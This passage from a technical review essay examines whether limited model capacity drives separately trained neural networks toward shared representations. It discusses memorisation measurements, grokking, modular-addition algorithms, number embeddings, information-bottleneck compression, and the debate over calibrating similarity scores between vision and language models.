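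Autoencoders have nevertheless revealed some similarity between separately trained models that comparing neurons missed. Longon and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds. In the deeper layers, autoencoder features matched better across each pair than neurons did, as expected if the networks store similar features in different arrangements. In a middle layer of ResNet-50, the features matched worse than neurons did, perhaps because the autoencoders' errors outweighed the benefit.

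Liu and colleagues compared layers of DINO and CLIP, two kinds of image network. In most cases, one network's autoencoder features predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. However, the team trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, partly to reconstruct one network's activations from the other's, which favours that result.

Ghosh and colleagues cite further evidence from Lan and colleagues, who found that autoencoder features span similar spaces even in different language models. Similarity between these spaces is a weaker result than similarity between individual features. To measure how much features differ because of the models themselves, researchers would have to train several autoencoders on each model and check whether features match less often between models than between autoencoders trained on the same model.

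## Language models too small to store their training text

Language models train on far more text than their parameters can store. If limited capacity pushes different AI systems toward shared representations, language models should be among the clearest examples.

### Measuring storage with random strings

The better a language model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to encode it, because encoding a token takes log₂(1/p) bits if the model gave it probability p. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used this relationship in *How much do language models memorize?* to measure how many bits a model can store.

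Ordinary text is unsuitable for measuring how much a model stores, since a model can predict the answer to a sum either because it stored that sum or because it can add. The researchers therefore trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, specifying that token takes only 1 more bit, so the parameters must supply the other 10. Adding up the bits the parameters supply across the training set gives the number of bits stored.

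The models used the GPT-2 architecture and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. As the training set grew, the models stored more bits, until storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised average storage only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

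Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. To interpolate, it would have to predict every token of its training text with near certainty. Suppose each token carries 3 bits of information that could not be predicted even with perfect knowledge of the language. The model could then store only about 1/1,500 of the information it would need.

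This calculation extends the estimate to a model 400 times larger than any that Morris and colleagues tested with random strings, but the conclusion hardly depends on the estimate's exact value. Even if all 16 bits of each parameter stored text, the model would have less than 0.01 bits per token. This is an average, so a model can still store some passages word for word if it keeps almost nothing of the rest.

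### Generalising with and without room to memorise

Morris and colleagues measured memorisation of real text as the bits a model saved beyond those saved by a reference model trained on much more text. As the training set grew, models at first memorised more. Once the set held more information than the model could store, memorisation fell and predictions on new text began to improve. Error on new text peaked near the point where the information in the training set equalled the model's capacity, both measured in bits, so double descent appeared here too.

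The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether the models completed the passages exactly. Models with very small training sets completed every passage, but those with large training sets completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so a successful completion no longer showed that a model had stored the text.

One practitioner describes a similar contrast in a forum comment. A network that reached 97% accuracy in training learned only associations specific to its corpus. The same design, trained on a corpus too large to memorise, reached 42.75% and learned concepts that carried over to unseen novels. The comparison was uncontrolled, so the larger corpus might have helped for reasons other than being too large to memorise.

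Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a model without room for individual examples has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that networks with spare capacity can generalise just as promptly. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible pairs and testing on the rest. Some networks trained on such tasks grok, meaning they fit their training examples long before they get new ones right.

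Song and Ye measured capacity with random labels and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their networks, training and kind of data all differ from those of Morris and colleagues, so neither figure applies to all transformers. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 examples, and storing their answers as if they were random takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters. Networks slightly smaller than this already learned the rule. Larger networks could have memorised the answers, but up to a certain size they also learned the rule without delay. Only networks above that size consistently memorised first and generalised later.

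The researchers explain this as a race. They timed how long each network took to memorise random labels and how long it took to learn division, and found that consistent grokking began near the size at which memorising became the faster of the two. Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the prediction. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

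epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × exp(11.1 × f)

A network with twice the capacity it needs (f = 0.5) takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise its labels, while one with ten times the capacity takes about 37. Capacity therefore affects what a network learns even when it could store every label, because a network with little spare capacity memorises so slowly that it learns the rule first. Training time mattered in a similar way for the image generators that agreed until they began to copy. A language model with a thousandth of the storage it would need can't memorise the whole text, however long it trains.

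These experiments all show that a single model generalises, but none compares the representations of two models, which can both generalise perfectly in different ways.

### Different ways to add on a clock

Researchers have worked out how small networks compute modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add this way with 59 numbers and found at least two algorithms that reach 100% accuracy on new sums.

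Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The network represents a as (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. In the Clock algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of its two inputs, which adds their angles, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is highest for the correct answer. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The average lies along a line whose direction depends on a + b, but its distance from the centre depends on a − b, so the score becomes

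|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Because of the extra factor, a single circle cannot distinguish between different sums when the inputs lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre of the circle, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and all six together gave 100%.

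A network's design affected which algorithm it learned. Clock networks need attention, the part of a transformer that can multiply inputs together. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks learned Pizza below a fairly sharp threshold and Clock above it. The threshold rose with width, so widening a network without changing its attention can switch it from Clock to Pizza. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

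These results count against the idea that good generalisation implies a shared representation, but they provide little evidence about the effects of limited storage. Storing the answers to all 3,481 possible sums modulo 59 would take about 20,000 bits, or some 26,000 parameters at Song and Ye's rate. Most of the networks in the experiments had a width of 128. A standard attention layer of that width alone has about 65,000 parameters, so these networks learned a rule even though they had room to store every answer.

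*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different the Clock and Pizza algorithms are. It re-examines a network of each kind and finds the same scheme in both, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at a regular spacing, such as every fourth number, which narrows the answer to a set of candidates. Together, several groups with different spacings single out one answer.

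Networks that share this scheme can still have unrelated representations. Because 59 is prime, any spacing k works equally well, and there are 29 circles that are not mirror images of each other. As with the 12 orders of the pentagon, the task does not determine which ones a network uses. Circles with different spacings have a CKA of zero. If two networks each used three circles chosen at random and weighted equally, the CKA between their embeddings would average about 0.1.

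### Numbers in language models

Ordinary text favors some representations of numbers over others, because people write numbers in base ten. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) used representational similarity analysis to compare eight language models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. The analysis covered their input embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token. In every pair of models, the embeddings were more similar for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were also the same in all eight models.

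All eight models are far too small to store their training text, and this limit applies to ordinary words as much as to numbers. Limited capacity alone therefore can't explain why the models' representations agree more closely for numbers than for ordinary words. Numbers have an unusually regular structure that every large body of text reflects.

The agreement in frequencies is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the embeddings of 0 to 999. These patterns appeared in every system they examined, from recent large models to word embeddings that predate transformers. They also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved.

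The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of web text:

| System | Score for the last digit (0 is chance, 100 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, trained with Muon | 85 |
| Mamba-2, trained with AdamW | 80 |
| Gated DeltaNet, trained with Muon | 78 |
| Transformer, trained with AdamW | 72 |
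| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| word2vec | 29 |
| LSTM | about 0 |

Muon is a newer training method than AdamW. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are recent recurrent networks, and the LSTM is an older one. Word2vec is an early method that gives each word a fixed vector. The LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer, but the last digit could not be read from the LSTM.

A one-dimensional embedding shows how this can happen. Suppose a network places each number at its last digit plus B times the rest of the number. With B = 0.01, the numbers 7, 17 and 997 are at 7, 7.01 and 7.99, so numbers with the same last digit are grouped together. With B = 10, each number is at its own value, so 17 is between 16 and 18 and the last digits are mixed. The average positions of the ten last digits have the same spacing in both cases, and that spacing determines the total strength of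 the period-10 signal.

Capacity doesn't explain the differences in the table. The transformer and the two recent recurrent networks had about 320 million parameters each, enough to store roughly 0.1 bits per token at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. The LSTM was somewhat smaller. All four were far too small to store their training text, yet the LSTM organised numbers differently. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Giving it residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, restored part of the structure.

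The training text also mattered. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each passage with a sequence of numbers from other documents, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they drew every number independently at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. The periodic signals survived both changes, so they depend only on how often each number occurs, while a readable last digit depends on the contexts in which numbers occur.

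Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. Two training methods led to the same structure when the numbers had up to nine digits and took several tokens each. When the numbers had up to three digits and took one token each, the representations varied with the training method and the random seed, and one run never learned to generalise.

The second result may have a cause other than compression. The two tasks do differ in how easily a network could store the answers. The three-digit task has only about 500,000 different sums, which a network with 300 million parameters could store dozens of times over, while the nine-digit task has around 10¹⁸ possible pairs. But the researchers point out that the tasks also differ in tokenization. When a number spans several tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and a network of any size has to solve that smaller problem.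 Their experiment with six-digit numbers in base 16 suggests that abundant data isn't enough. That task also has far more possible sums than a network can store, yet the signals appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers stayed at chance.

### What a language model keeps about its input

The argument so far concerns stored bits. *Learning is Forgetting* measures compression in the activations instead, asking how much they retain about the current text and how much of that helps to predict what follows. If X is the text up to a given token, Z the activations at that token and Y the text after it, the information bottleneck favours representations that minimise

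I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

The first term, complexity, is the information kept about the input, and the second, expressivity, is the information about the text that follows. A larger β favors keeping more information about the input. The study scores each model by expressivity divided by complexity. The score can't exceed 1 because activations computed from the input can't hold more information about the text that follows than about the input itself.

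These quantities are difficult to estimate for activations with thousands of dimensions, so the researchers scale each activation vector to length 1 and pick 100 random directions. They divide each vector among the directions, giving larger shares to the closer ones, and average the shares over 10,000 samples of web text. The entropy of these averaged shares measures how widely the activations spread. They repeat the calculation using only the activations for one token, such as "river". The typical drop in entropy is the information the activations carry about which token the model is processing. They average the results over all layers.

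OLMo2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, went through two phases. It first gained information about the following text. Then, as its prediction error began to level off, it lost information about its input and its score moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 also failed to approach the bound.

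A simple version of the compression explanation predicts the reverse, since the smallest models have the least room and should discard the most. A comparison with Pythia, an older family of models, also goes against that prediction. Pythia 1.4B trained on 300 billion tokens and OLMo2 1B on 4 trillion, so Pythia had room for about 0.017 bits per token and OLMo2 for about 0.0009. Late in training, Pythia 1.4B compressed its input better than OLMo2 1B did. More room didn't always help. Pythia 6.9B was still adding information when training ended, and the researchers consider it undertrained. They suggest that a model must reach a certain size to compress data of a given complexity well, which fits the ample-capacity view.

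Across 47 open models, the score correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52). Complexity had a weaker, negative correlation with performance (−0.38), and expressivity alone had almost none (0.08). Preference information, meaning how much the activations reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer, had the strongest correlation (0.76). Raters' preferences partly reflect which answer is correct, so this correlation may come from the models' ability to recognise correct answers.

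Models might also keep different information because of post-training, the stage at which developers train a model to give answers people prefer. An essay from Princeton University describes this stage as a change in the target of the compression. Information about what people want becomes more useful, while information that helped only to continue a text becomes less so. In rate-distortion terms, the developers change the error measure, which was the difference between systems A and B. The evidence is mixed. Llama models held more preference information after post-training, with little change in complexity, and so did Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern.

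### Near the same bound with different contents

*Learning is Forgetting* reports that models from many families end up near the bound, and near the same point on it, but that each model compresses differently. These findings could both be true, but the evidence for each has weaknesses.

The bound is the line where complexity equals expressivity, which the researchers acknowledge is generally looser than the true information-bottleneck frontier. Suppose the input is a single random bit and the following text repeats it 90% of the time. A representation that keeps the bit has a complexity of 1 and an expressivity of 0.53. It scores 0.53 instead of 1, even though no representation of that complexity can do better. The score can be used to rank models on the same text, but not to measure how far any of them is from the best possible compression. The researchers tried to compute the true frontier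 numerically, but the method failed for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens.

The models read up to 512 tokens at a time, but the estimates cover sequences of at most four, because longer ones recur too rarely. Scores were closer to 1 for longer sequences, which the study interprets as better compression of context. But rarity alone would also move scores toward 1. If every sequence in the sample occurred only once, the tokens before a given point would identify its activation exactly, and so would the tokens after it. The two estimates would then be equal, and even an untrained model would score 1. Real samples contain repeats, so the effect is only partial, but some of the four-token estimates fell beyond the bound, which is impossible for the true values.

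The two-phase pattern comes from earlier experiments on small image classifiers, and researchers already disagreed about whether generalisation requires compression. *Learning is Forgetting* cites Saxe and colleagues (2019), who found that the compression phase can depend on the type of nonlinearity in the neurons, and Goldfeld and colleagues (2019), who found that networks can generalise without compression. The new results extend the pattern to large transformers, but a correlation across 47 finished models doesn't establish that compression improved performance, since the better models may also have had better data and longer training.

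Even exact measurements of complexity and expressivity couldn't establish that models share a representation. Suppose a text contains two independent bits that are equally useful for predicting what follows. One model keeps only the first bit and another keeps only the second. Each has a complexity of 1 and an expressivity of 1, so both lie at the same point on the bound, but their activations are independent. *Learning is Forgetting* finds that models differ in how much information they keep about single tokens, longer sequences and human preferences, but testing whether two models keep the same information requires comparing their activations on the same inputs.

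## Vision and language models compared as they grow

Huh and colleagues compared the activations of many trained models on the same inputs, and their results largely started the current debate about shared representations. They first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training objective. They grouped the models by how many of a benchmark's tasks each could solve, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap on photographs of places. The models that solved the most tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied much more.

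A language model can't process a photograph, so Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and their captions to language models. For each picture, they measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model matched the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting web text overlapped more with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16. That is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

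### Three proposed causes

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for the growing similarity. One is that training a model on more tasks leaves fewer solutions that work for all of them, which is the contravariance principle again.

Greater capacity is another possible reason that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. If there is a best representation, small models may miss it in different ways, while large ones can all reach it. This is the opposite of the limited-capacity explanation, in which a shortage of capacity makes models alike. Which is right depends on whether small models fall short in the same way. They do in the rate-distortion example, since every 1-bit system with the same source and error measure keeps only the first component, but small networks with different designs may not.

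The third cause is a bias towards simple solutions. The capacity argument depends on this bias because a larger model can express the best representation but also many more complicated ways to fit the same data, so extra capacity alone should allow more variety. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend towards simple fits, and that larger ones do so more strongly. This bias would have much the same effect as a limit on capacity, except that the model could have stored more.

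They also describe what the shared endpoint might be. In their idealised world, events occur in sequence, and each event has exactly one picture and one description. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of its representations of a and b becomes, up to a constant,

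log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose bridges and rivers each make up 10% of observations. If nearby pairs consisted of a bridge and a river 1% of the time, that would be chance, and the logarithm would be zero. If they did so 5% of the time, it would be about 1.6. These probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a vision model and a language model would end up with the same table of inner products.

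*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* objects that this table would cover billions of items, while a typical representation has at most about 4,096 dimensions. A representation could match the table exactly only if the table had no more than a few thousand independent directions, and the paper reports no known evidence that it does. Otherwise, even a very large model can keep only part of the table. Limited width would then still matter at the endpoint, and two models would keep the same part only if they had similar data and similar criteria for what to keep.

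### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models get higher scores partly by chance. Consider two layers of d neurons whose activations are independent random numbers. On n inputs, their CKA is not zero but approximately

d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level of CKA is 0.2 for 256 neurons, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. Larger language models are usually wider, so their CKA with a vision model could rise even if they had no more in common with it than smaller ones do. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, regardless of width.

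Deeper models also tend to get higher reported scores by chance. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers will match, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 scores, and the highest of 768 chance scores will typically exceed the highest of the 100 from two 10-layer models.

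To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that pictures no longer have their own, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they have a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. They convert the real score s into

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

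They applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining difference, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. Even among close neighbours, the models did not agree on the distances.

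### Whether the calibration removes a real trend

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration itself can remove a trend. They use an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling:

average chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

P is the effective number of dimensions over which a layer's activations vary. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. For the four-component source with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, P is 1.65 because the first component accounts for most of the variance. For two layers with a P of 100, the CKA expected by chance on 1,024 inputs is about 0.1.

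P differs between layers. When researchers calibrate the highest score in a search over layers, the threshold depends on the largest chance score of any pair of layers. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.5 and its largest chance score is 0.2, while a larger model's are 0.6 and 0.45. Calibration lowers the small model's score to 0.375 and the larger model's to 0.27, so the small model now scores higher. This correction is fair if the same layers produced both the 0.6 and the 0.45. If they didn't, calibration lowers the larger model's score because of layers that didn't produce it.

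Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA with vision models in four families of language models:

| Family | Parameters | Size trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

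The trend held in Pythia, where the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters while the threshold rose by only 0.0063. In the other families, the largest chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the direction of the calibrated trend did not change in any of the four families. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

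This seems right, but their results don't establish that the trend is real either. On LLaMA-1, they also calibrated each pair of layers before searching for the best pair, which should have prevented the mismatch between layers. They expected the trend to keep its direction, but it reversed again, to −0.88. The study includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three sizes fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

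How the activations are prepared also matters. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before scaling each activation vector to length 1. With both steps, the BLOOMZ trends at mid depth, after subtracting the average chance score, were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap. With scaling alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Neighbour overlap holds up well under calibration, but its growth with model size can depend on whether extreme values are cut off, a choice few readers would notice.

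### Agreement on neighbours and agreement on distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole set of inputs and depends on numerical distances, while neighbour overlap covers small neighbourhoods and depends only on which inputs are in them. To separate these differences, the paper adds a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances.

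The measure used by You and colleagues is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the shortest total length. For 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, some of which have to connect distant groups. The score is the proportion of links that two models have in common. After calibration, this score generally grew with model size, much as neighbour overlap did, and all 204 pairs of models scored above chance. They therefore think that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

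However, the spanning tree is less global than it looks, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The remaining links, which carry the information about distant groups, matched more often than expected by chance, but no trend with model size has been established.

You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances as well. A shared link between two inputs counted in full only if its length was the same in both models, after rescaling, and otherwise received the weight

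exp(−|log(length in A) − log(length in B)| / t)

A smaller t makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link's weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value on average, and the figures for the tree were nearly the same. The growth in scores with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the drop itself because a stricter test has to lower the scores.

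Models could agree on neighbours and disagree on distances simply because they had different training objectives. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealised model with unlimited data and two contrastive objectives. If one objective leads to a squared distance D between two inputs, the other leads to

2 × (1 − exp(−D / 2t))

where t is a setting of the learner called its temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order of all distances is the same, so every input keeps its neighbours, but CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners have. The data determine the order here, and the objective determines the spacing.

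Real vision and language models differ by more than such a stretch. When Shi and colleagues predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, using a curve instead of a straight line typically explained only 0.04% or 0.12% more of the mismatch, depending on the layer. Most of the mismatch is in which inputs are closer together.

### From a thousand captions to millions

In a set of 1,024 captioned pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so two models agree on it because they have no better option. With a million pictures, a vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models still agree when they have more pictures to choose from.

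One study kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours per picture, the overlap between DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million pictures. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

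The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. One per cent of 1,024 is about ten neighbours, while one per cent of 15 million is 150,000, enough to cover a broad category such as vehicles. Among a million pictures, the overlap increased with language-model capability when measured over one per cent of the collection, but not when measured over ten neighbours. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories much more than fine distinctions.

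Shi and colleagues respond that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection, so part of the fall reflects a change of scale. That is true, but their measurements also support a difference between comparing vision models with language models and comparing models of the same kind. When they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 between vision and language models. It fell more slowly between vision models and hardly at all between small language models trained from different seeds.

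Koepke and colleagues also tested whether richer captions would close the gap. They had a model describe ImageNet photographs in up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the similarity between two vision models by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by representational similarity analysis, which here ranked all the distances. Similarity was highest when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of each representation, and it fell as they added weaker ones.

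Vision models agree with each other about the weaker directions, so those directions aren't noise. A photograph and its caption are different sources, even when they describe the same scene. Vision and language models can therefore share the strong components and still differ consistently in the weak ones, with or without a limit on capacity. Systems A and B in the rate-distortion example differed in a similar way, since both kept the first component but gave different priority to the fourth.

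### Whether newer language models continue the trend

The original results came from models released by early 2024. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with 55 language models, including recent ones, and four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The recent models scored higher on the benchmarks, but their overlap with DINOv2 did not increase correspondingly. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have. The old trend partly continued on two easier tests, which mostly measure text prediction and common sense.

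Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, blame the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap with a vision model and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with those captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. When they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so the quality of the captions mattered more than their length. Performance on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with overlap, presumably because arithmetic has little to do with what pictures show.

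These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across old and new models together, while the earlier test was whether new models continue a line through the old ones. A curve that rises and then levels off would produce both results.

Herbst and colleagues also found overlaps above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models on two datasets with informative captions. That is higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind. On Wikipedia captions, about 100 dimensions of each representation captured most of the overlap, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. The shared part would therefore fit in a much narrower layer, but a narrow layer would not necessarily have learned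 it, because the researchers reduced the dimensions only after training.

### What growth with size shows about capacity

None of these trends isolates the effect of capacity. Huh and colleagues sorted their vision models by performance rather than size, and larger models are usually also trained on more data and for longer. Performance may not be the direct cause either, since most of the similarity between image networks appears in the first epoch of training.

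The Pythia family comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest model in the table could store about 0.0008 bits per token and the largest about 0.08. Both are far below the roughly 3 bits per token that memorising the text might take. Within this range, models with more capacity were more similar to vision models, and the trend remained after calibration. This counts against the simplest version of the compression explanation, in which the tightest limit produces the most similarity. The trend fits the view that the smaller models lack the capacity to learn what vision models also learn. None of these models could store more than a small fraction of its training set, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a model can store all of it.

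Even in Pythia, larger models are wider, so reduced superposition alone could raise their scores. Liu and colleagues' formula gives two layers that hold the same 10,000 features in unrelated directions a CKA of 0.05 at a width of 512 and 0.29 at a width of 4,096. Shuffling the captions doesn't correct for this, because it removes only chance similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers some evidence of this effect. Across 30 sets of representations, features found by sparse autoencoders overlapped less in wider models.

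The same paper varies the amount of data without changing the models, by comparing how pairs of language models and text-embedding models represent common and rare English words. The models agreed less on rare words, and the drop in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if the differences came from sampling error. The pattern held among words of one grammatical type and among words that were a single token in every model. Model size can't explain a difference between words within the same pair of models, but limited capacity still could, because a model that can't learn every word well reduces its training error most by learning the common ones.

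The paper also uses regression to predict the similarity of 435 pairs of models from their size, depth, width, training data, release year and other properties. Similarity was higher when both models had trained on a lot of data and when both were recent. But these properties rise together in finished models, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects.

### Shared examples and shared tasks

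In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how shared training data affects similarity. They trained pairs of networks of the same design on training sets of equal size and varied the share of examples the sets had in common, from none to all. In image classifiers and small language models, CKA rose steadily with the overlap. Networks that compress and reconstruct pictures were a partial exception. Similarity was lower on inputs unlike the training data, such as handwritten digits for a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. A December 2025 comparison of nearly sixty scientific models likewise found little similarity on inputs far from the training data.

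This experiment kept the size of the networks and their training sets fixed, so capacity relative to the data can't explain the rise. Large language models draw on many of the same sources, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Some of their similarity probably comes from this overlap, but how much is unclear because the experiment used small networks of fixed size. Shared examples should matter most when networks can memorise them, as with the image generators that gave similar results because they copied the same photographs, and less when a model can store only a tiny fraction of its text.

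Li and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the pictures the same. Each picture contained a coloured shape and digit. In the easiest version, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In later versions the networks had to name more properties, until both named the shape, the digit and the colour. The networks' similarity rose as their tasks overlapped more. But the number of possible answers also grew, from 8 or 10 to 800, so harder tasks could have contributed to the rise, as the contravariance principle predicts.

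In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) held both size and data fixed and tracked similarity during training. They trained identical networks to predict what would happen next in simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a rope. Each network received its input through a different pretrained vision model. Over ten epochs, networks that used either of two kinds of vision transformer generally became more similar to a reference network that used a third kind, while a network that used a ResNet did not. All the predictors had the same capacity, so the difference must come from how the vision models represented the images.

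### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what capacity contributes, researchers would have to vary model size with the data fixed, and the amount of data with model size fixed. Small language models would be enough. At 3.6 bits per parameter, and assuming that each token carries 3 bits that a model could only memorise, their capacity relative to the data would be roughly as follows:

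| Parameters | 1.2 million tokens | 12 million tokens | 120 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | 1 |

For each cell, the researchers would train several models on separate samples from the same source and compare their representations of new text. If the ratio of capacity to data determines how similar the models are, cells with the same ratio should have about the same similarity, and similarity should fall as the ratio rises well above 1. If ample capacity makes models more similar, similarity should rise down each column, even when the larger models could store their whole training set. If the amount of data determines similarity, it should rise along each row and change little down the columns.

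Parts of this experiment have already been done. Vyas and colleagues found that wider networks became more alike when they trained mostly on fresh data, and Umar and Laio varied the amount of data at a fixed size. Neither study covers the whole table, and a full version would have to avoid the problems that have divided researchers over vision and language models. Adding layers without widening them would keep superposition from changing the scores. The researchers running the experiment should choose which layers to compare before seeing any results, and report overlap for both small and large neighbourhoods. They would also have to train some models for much longer than others, so that the large ones use their capacity.

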